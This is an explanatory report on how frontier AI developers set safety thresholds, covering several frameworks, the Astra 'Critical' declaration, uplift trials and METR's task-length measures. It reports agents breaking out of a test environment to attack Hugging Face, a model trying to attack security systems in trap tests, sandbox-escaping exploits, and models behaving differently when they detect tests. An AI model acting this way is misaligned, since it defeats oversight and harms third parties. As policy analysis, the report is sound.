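# Who should set the numerical thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks?

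## What is a safety threshold, and what decisions go into one?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since late 2023, more than a dozen developers of these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. The frameworks cover only a few extreme dangers. Most address AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with large cyberattacks, and many also address AI systems that escape human control or sharply speed up AI research. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards.

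A safety threshold turns a general promise of care into a conditional one: if a model can do a certain thing, the developer must take a certain step before releasing it or training it further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first marks the ability that could enable extreme harm. Once a model has that ability, the second sets how good its safeguards must be for release or further training.

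One reason to set a safety threshold in advance is that safeguards against weapons risks can take a lot of time and money to build, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. Another is that a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable.

### Compute, capability and risk

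A compute threshold is a limit on the number of computing operations used for training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Developers can count these operations and forecast the total before training starts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, regards training compute as a useful proxy for capability. However, better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and growing budgets push more models over any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU figure by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that regulators should use compute to identify models for notification and closer testing, and that the choice of safeguards should depend on later evidence.

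A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which the framework requires a stated response. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers whose policies contain such thresholds. Testers can examine an ability directly, and an ability is closer to harm than a count of operations is. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an ability is only a source of risk, because the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well defended their targets are. Many thresholds are defined in terms of "uplift", meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. A phrase like "meaningful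 uplift" gives no number, so two assessors can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. US aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Such limits directly address what the public cares about, but frontier AI lacks the long operating record and well-understood ways of failing that aviation has. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is.

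### From tolerable harm to a test score

In practice, a developer's staff usually check a test cut-off, which is the score or result on a particular evaluation that they take to show that a model has reached a capability threshold. That cut-off depends on several earlier decisions, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

The first decision is how much harm to tolerate, which is a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that regulators in other fields have set for accidents killing 1,000 people. A UK limit for transporting dangerous substances accepts a yearly probability of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels accepts one in 100 billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and the differences between the activities are hardly large enough to explain that gap.

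Whoever picks the figure must also decide which events it covers, over what period, and where. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. By the same logic, a limit for AI-assisted biological attacks alone should be lower than a limit for every kind of AI-related catastrophe.

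Developers have mostly left this part of the chain vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as roughly thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It criticized OpenAI for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to that definition. A definition of severity also doesn't specify how probable the harm is allowed to be.

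Tracing how a model could lead to harm is mainly technical work. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, running from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and evading detection. The chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Perfect advice on planning can therefore raise the chance of that stage to at most one, and the attacker may still fail in the laboratory. But if a stage can be completed in more than one way, analysts who count only one will understate the danger.

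The next decision is how much capability makes the path too likely. Specialists estimate how far an ability would raise the chance of success above a baseline, which can be a fixed date, such as 2023, or whatever tools and models are already available. With a moving baseline, each release may add only a little to what rival models already allow, so no release crosses the threshold even as the total risk rises. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids it but may hold back a careful developer while competitors carry on. Choosing between them is therefore a value judgement within a technical step. Developers also have to specify whose chance of success they mean, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

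Choosing which test result shows the capability is a hard technical problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that standard tests can show whether an ability exists but are a poor guide to how likely or damaging its use would be. Experts at their workshop broadly agreed that tests should be tailored to particular risk scenarios, and some worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. For cyberattacks, there is at least a test that requires a model to complete a 32-step intrusion in a simulated corporate network from start to finish. But Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole path, is widely accepted and is still hard enough to separate the strongest models.

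Because test results can be wrong, the cut-off needs a safety margin between it and the level thought dangerous. The likely size of the error is a technical question. How cautious to be is a value judgement, because a wider margin delays more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through. Koessler and colleagues favour wider margins where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a margin that allows for models improving after the test, testers failing to draw out a model's full ability, and users getting round the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often fail to include a safety margin.

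Last, someone must decide what happens when a model reaches the threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers treat a threshold as a point where they must stop development or rule out release, while others treat it as a point where they can continue if they add stronger safeguards. Engineers can test whether those safeguards work, but deciding whether to accept the remaining risk again requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable.

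### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a society will tolerate AI adding 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk of a mass-casualty attack. Without AI, there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, so the existing risk is about 20 in a million a year. Adding the tolerated 100 in a million brings the limit to 120 in a million. If there are still 20 attempts a year, an AI model could raise each one's chance of success to 6 in a million, six times the original chance, without exceeding that limit.

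Now suppose there are really 200 attempts a year. The existing risk is 200 in a million and the permitted total is 300 in a million, so each attempt can have a chance of at most 1.5 in a million. The model may now raise the chance only 1.5-fold, although the model is the same and nobody has changed their mind about how much harm to accept.

If R is the tolerated added risk, N the number of attempts and p the chance of success without AI, the model may multiply p by at most 1 + R/(N × p), provided that it does not change the number of attempts. If it also attracts new attackers, the same permitted total risk is spread over more attempts, so the permitted multiple is lower.

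| Case (invented numbers) | Attempts a year | Tolerated added risk a year | Permitted multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Ten times less tolerance | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 |
| The model doubles the number of attempts | 20, rising to 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |

A factual disagreement about attackers can therefore move the threshold by exactly as much as a moral disagreement about how many deaths to tolerate. A developer that wants a looser threshold can lower its estimate of the number of attempted attacks instead of arguing publicly for accepting more deaths.

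The safety margin makes the problem worse. If uplift tests can be wrong by a factor of two, a cautious developer would set the cut-off at half the permitted multiple. In the starting case, that puts the cut-off at threefold. Where the permitted multiple is 1.5, the cut-off falls to 0.75, and no model could pass, because even one that gave attackers no help would have a multiple of 1.

Tenfold disagreements are realistic. Anterola and colleagues estimate real risks the same way, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. For cybercrime, where there are surveys and incident reports, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in yearly global damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For sophisticated biological attacks, they conclude that none of the three terms can be observed. The inputs are expert judgements,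 and there is no record of outcomes to correct them.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

To account for this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues propose that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Their first argument for having risk thresholds is that the public bears the harm and has no stake in test scores as such. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a developer treat different dangers consistently. Otherwise, it may unknowingly guard more strictly against a small biological risk than against a larger cyber risk. A limit set beforehand makes an unwelcome estimate harder to explain away and leaves developers free to find better safeguards instead of locking in today's.

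Koessler and colleagues consider four objections to this. The most serious is that the estimates are unreliable. Incidents are few, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. In the invented example, the developer could try to measure the multiple, but someone else would have the data on the number of attempts. Another objection is that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for any company to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can confine the limits to defined harms, especially large single events. A third is that companies will produce conveniently low estimates. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can check the figures or require outside assessors, each of whom estimates only one stage of an attack.

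Each time a company releases a model, it seems to decide implicitly what a life is worth and how cautious to be. The remaining objection is that people will not agree on these judgments, but because companies already make them, the disagreement is a reason to state the limit openly.

The estimation problem has no such answer, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform" capability thresholds, not determine them. A developer could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates count against, because the ability brings large benefits or because the estimates look weak. Some latitude is hard to avoid when the inputs can move the answer from sixfold to 1.5-fold, but it also gives a developer under commercial pressure a respectable way to set the estimate aside. The Frontier Model Forum took much the same position in its February 2025 brief, relying on capability thresholds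 for now and giving risk thresholds a larger role if estimates improve. The brief drew on the paper by Koessler and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

### Who could set the number

Developers currently have most of the freedom to set thresholds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even the EU's Code, which requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, lets them choose how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A legislature could write the number into law or leave it to a specialist agency. The number could also come from a standards body such as ISO or IEEE, where experts, mostly from industry, agree on technical standards, or from independent assessors who don't sell models. Four criteria help to compare these options: exposure to regulatory capture, in which an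 industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own; technical expertise; how easily the number can be soundly revised when knowledge changes; and the quality of the evidence behind it.

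## How do AI developers set their thresholds now?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how it had chosen that level, and to seek outside views, including those of its home government where appropriate. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company would choose its own level and judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

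The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for the Bletchley summit in 2023, had already listed setting risk thresholds in advance as a promising practice. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, so both had chosen a type of threshold before they signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI (2025) cited its existing framework when it reported on its progress towards those commitments. Both companies' current frameworks mostly describe what a model would have to be able to do to reach a threshold, and neither gives a probability of harm that the company would consider intolerable.

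### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working out rules for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. But version 3 of the framework doesn't seem to have appeared, so the 2025 thresholds still apply.

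OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. | None | Doubles the rate of AI progress, or can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a cost within a factor of five |
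| OpenAI, High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or amounts to a superhuman research scientist |

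Only the thresholds for AI research contain a rate or a cost. The biological thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and their numbers describe the scenario without specifying how much more likely an attack must become. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise lead a project to develop one. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

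Both companies fix a baseline for at least some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares a novice's chances with what they would have been using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed date prevents "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk to the last one. OpenAI's protection is incomplete, because its staff also consider rival models when they decide whether safeguards are good enough. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

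Anthropic's policy does not set a cyberattack threshold, which would specify the level of hacking ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The company can still assess the danger of cyberattacks in its regular risk reports, which must cover the dangers named in the policy and can cover others.

Google DeepMind calls a capability threshold a "Critical Capability Level". Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* explained that staff derive one by tracing the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to complete one of those routes. In that version, the biological threshold covered useful help to attackers with low to medium resources, and the cyber threshold covered help with high-impact attacks. In both cases, the help had to lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". For AI research, one threshold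 was progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another was full automation of any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. None of these thresholds includes a figure for the harm or the speed-up.

The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that Google DeepMind updated for this version, introduces "Tracked Capability Levels", which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. The other main change, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, was a higher standard of security against misuse, with added protection from insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.

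Other developers have used different kinds of threshold. Meta's framework of February 2025 based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which depended on what else attackers could obtain. In August 2025, xAI made test cut-offs a condition of deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These numbers are easy to check, but they measure how often a model misbehaves with its safeguards on, so a model could meet them while having very dangerous abilities.

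### Twofold or fivefold

The speed-up thresholds for AI research look like the most exact part of the frameworks. They are meant to detect when AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people can no longer control the risks.

Anthropic's threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without much AI help, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation of research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

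"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one year. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, so that together they multiply the effective scale of training by 9. Because the gains compound, two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. A company on this path would have to reach 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough either, since doubling the work that goes into research need not double the progress. An earlier wording allowed both readings, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April, in version 3.1.

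The July revision also clarified what happens if AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress run out and the overall rate stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The choice is coherent, but it means that AI could take over a large share of the company's research without meeting the acceleration condition. Only the condition about replacing staff might then be met. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

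OpenAI's Critical threshold can also be met in two ways. A superhuman research agent would meet it immediately. The threshold would also be met if a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, took one-fifth as long as equivalent progress did in 2024, and that faster pace lasted for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

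If a model generation normally takes 20 weeks, Anthropic's figure, a doubled pace, means one every 10 weeks, and OpenAI's fivefold figure means one every 4. A company that took 8 weeks would have more than doubled its pace but reached only half the speed OpenAI's figure requires. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ. Anthropic can also act on a speed-up it expects, while OpenAI's test needs months of results. Neither framework derives its figure from an estimate of how much speed people could safely handle.

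The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans for when a model reaches the research threshold include ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its internal AI work and an outside review of its risk report. The recommendations go further and call for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that stopped alone might let less careful ones set the pace. It does promise to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make that argument.

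### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, specialist staff write the threat models that the thresholds are based on, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves them. Before a release, staff run automated tests with cut-offs fixed in advance and send the results to the group. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. It also weighs other evidence and how reliable the tests were, so a score above the cut-off does not necessarily mean that the model has crossed the threshold. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it published the group's finding that neither model had reached the High threshold in any category.

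The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without its participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model may be released also decides where the thresholds lie, subject to the board.

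It is less clear who now does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

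At Anthropic, the chief executive also has the decisive role, but shares it with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a risk report that covers, among other things, whether the company believes it has crossed any thresholds. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps to choose its directors. The board and the trust must both approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that rival models already pose much of the risk. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

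Anthropic publishes an edited version of its risk report and shows the full version to at least 200 employees. Its policy requires an outside review when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust approves the reviewer and can request a review in other cases. A reviewer can publicly disagree with the company's conclusions but cannot block a release. The requirement also has a gap, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

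Google DeepMind requires a safety case review before it launches a model that has reached one of its critical levels, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, reports that a designated internal body must approve the safety case before broad deployment. Google DeepMind also publishes reports such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses a model against both the critical and the tracked levels and has a section on testing by independent groups.

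At all three companies, outsiders may test a model or comment on the evidence, but the company makes the finding. But Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### How OpenAI declared Astra "Critical"

OpenAI applied these procedures to its Astra model. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

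OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent for signs of dangerous behaviour, and said that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

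Another part of the delay came from an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks in response. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28 under new security requirements.

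Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version, Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

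Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra linked several previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, and much of it comes from attacks that worked on real software. Yet the definition requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, or new kinds of attack carried out from a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the first alternative, but the company described successes against only a few systems and did not say how many would count as "many". It concluded that the evidence taken together was enough. OpenAI reached a finding against its own interests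 despite the vague wording, but under the same wording it could also have called Astra a very strong High model.

To justify releasing Astra, OpenAI had to address both misuse by people and harmful actions the model might take by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps, based on the Hugging Face attack, to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. For the release, OpenAI added monitors that can stop suspicious activity and planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before extending them to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may mistakenly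 stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with its framework's rule about halting development, which requires a halt until the company has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI could argue that it paused the riskiest work and set new security requirements before resuming, and that its September announcement explained what the safeguards had to achieve. But it continued smaller-scale work on Astra in the meantime, and the framework still contained no Critical standard against which an outsider could check the new safeguards.

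The September announcement states that "we believe" the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, presented the finding to reporters, according to Axios. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate was to decide on release, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The announcement does not identify who made the decision or include the group's recommendation.

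## What evidence stands behind the developers' numbers?

OpenAI judged Astra by a benchmark score and by attacks that experts directed. Developers also use uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete. All four methods can support a test cut-off, but they measure different things.

### Trials, experts and benchmarks

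An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do harm. Anthropic published an early one in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Each group had at most about ten people. The internet group scored 25% on average and the assisted group 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

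Anthropic used a risk model to set its cut-offs, estimating that an uplift of 5 would add significant risk and that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The measured uplift was in the acceptable range, but it would have reached 2.8 if the assisted group's average had been 70%, seven points higher than it was. In groups this small, a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic released the AI model with stronger safeguards anyway, because it could not rule out that they were needed. Readers can check how the uplift was calculated from the scores, but the card gives only a brief account of where 2.8 and 5 came from.

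Someone with a good written plan is also still far from having a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a typical single task, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, but the range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. The trial had no cut-off for a dangerous result. It ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had replaced the models it tested by the time the results came out.

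Expert red-teaming is faster. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or direct it in an attack, and then judge how far the model got. They can find abilities that no prepared test covers, but the result is an opinion that a different panel might not share.

Benchmarks are even cheaper, because a developer can run the same questions on every new model and set the cut-off at the score of human experts. But a high score may not translate into good performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark results.

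### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's "time horizon" expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

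P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means even odds on a task that takes a person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time.

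The method works less well as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to one half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a cut-off at 24 hours, that result could not have shown whether the model had passed it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

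Longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay several professionals to spend days on each one, and some of them will fail. METR also more often has to estimate how long the longest tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measured pace of progress is therefore more reliable than the measured level a model has reached, but most capability thresholds concern the level.

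Equal ratios between time horizons also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

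In November 2026, METR changed its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of the results from the new tests. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it cannot easily check whether a research direction was worth choosing. A threshold for replacing research staff depends heavily on such judgments, which tests measure least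 well.

Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the length of the tasks AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so these ratios are not a clean measure of error, but a cut-off based on the benchmark could trigger far too early.

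Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. More testing reduces random error, but it does not correct the results if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, the reviewers were concerned that awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment.

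### Anthropic's research threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the pace of progress, has had more outside scrutiny than any other number in a safety framework. The scrutiny began with a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

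In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

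METR published that review on November 5, together with a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

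The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most fit the data about equally well.

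The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Including the unreleased models rules that out. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a rise at about 1.6 times the earlier pace also fits well.

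There are several other figures for the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated the speed-up in their own work at about twelvefold.

| What is being compared | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 | Anthropic |
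| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | about 12 | Brinsa |
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Brinsa |
| AECI scores, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | Bot Mutiny |
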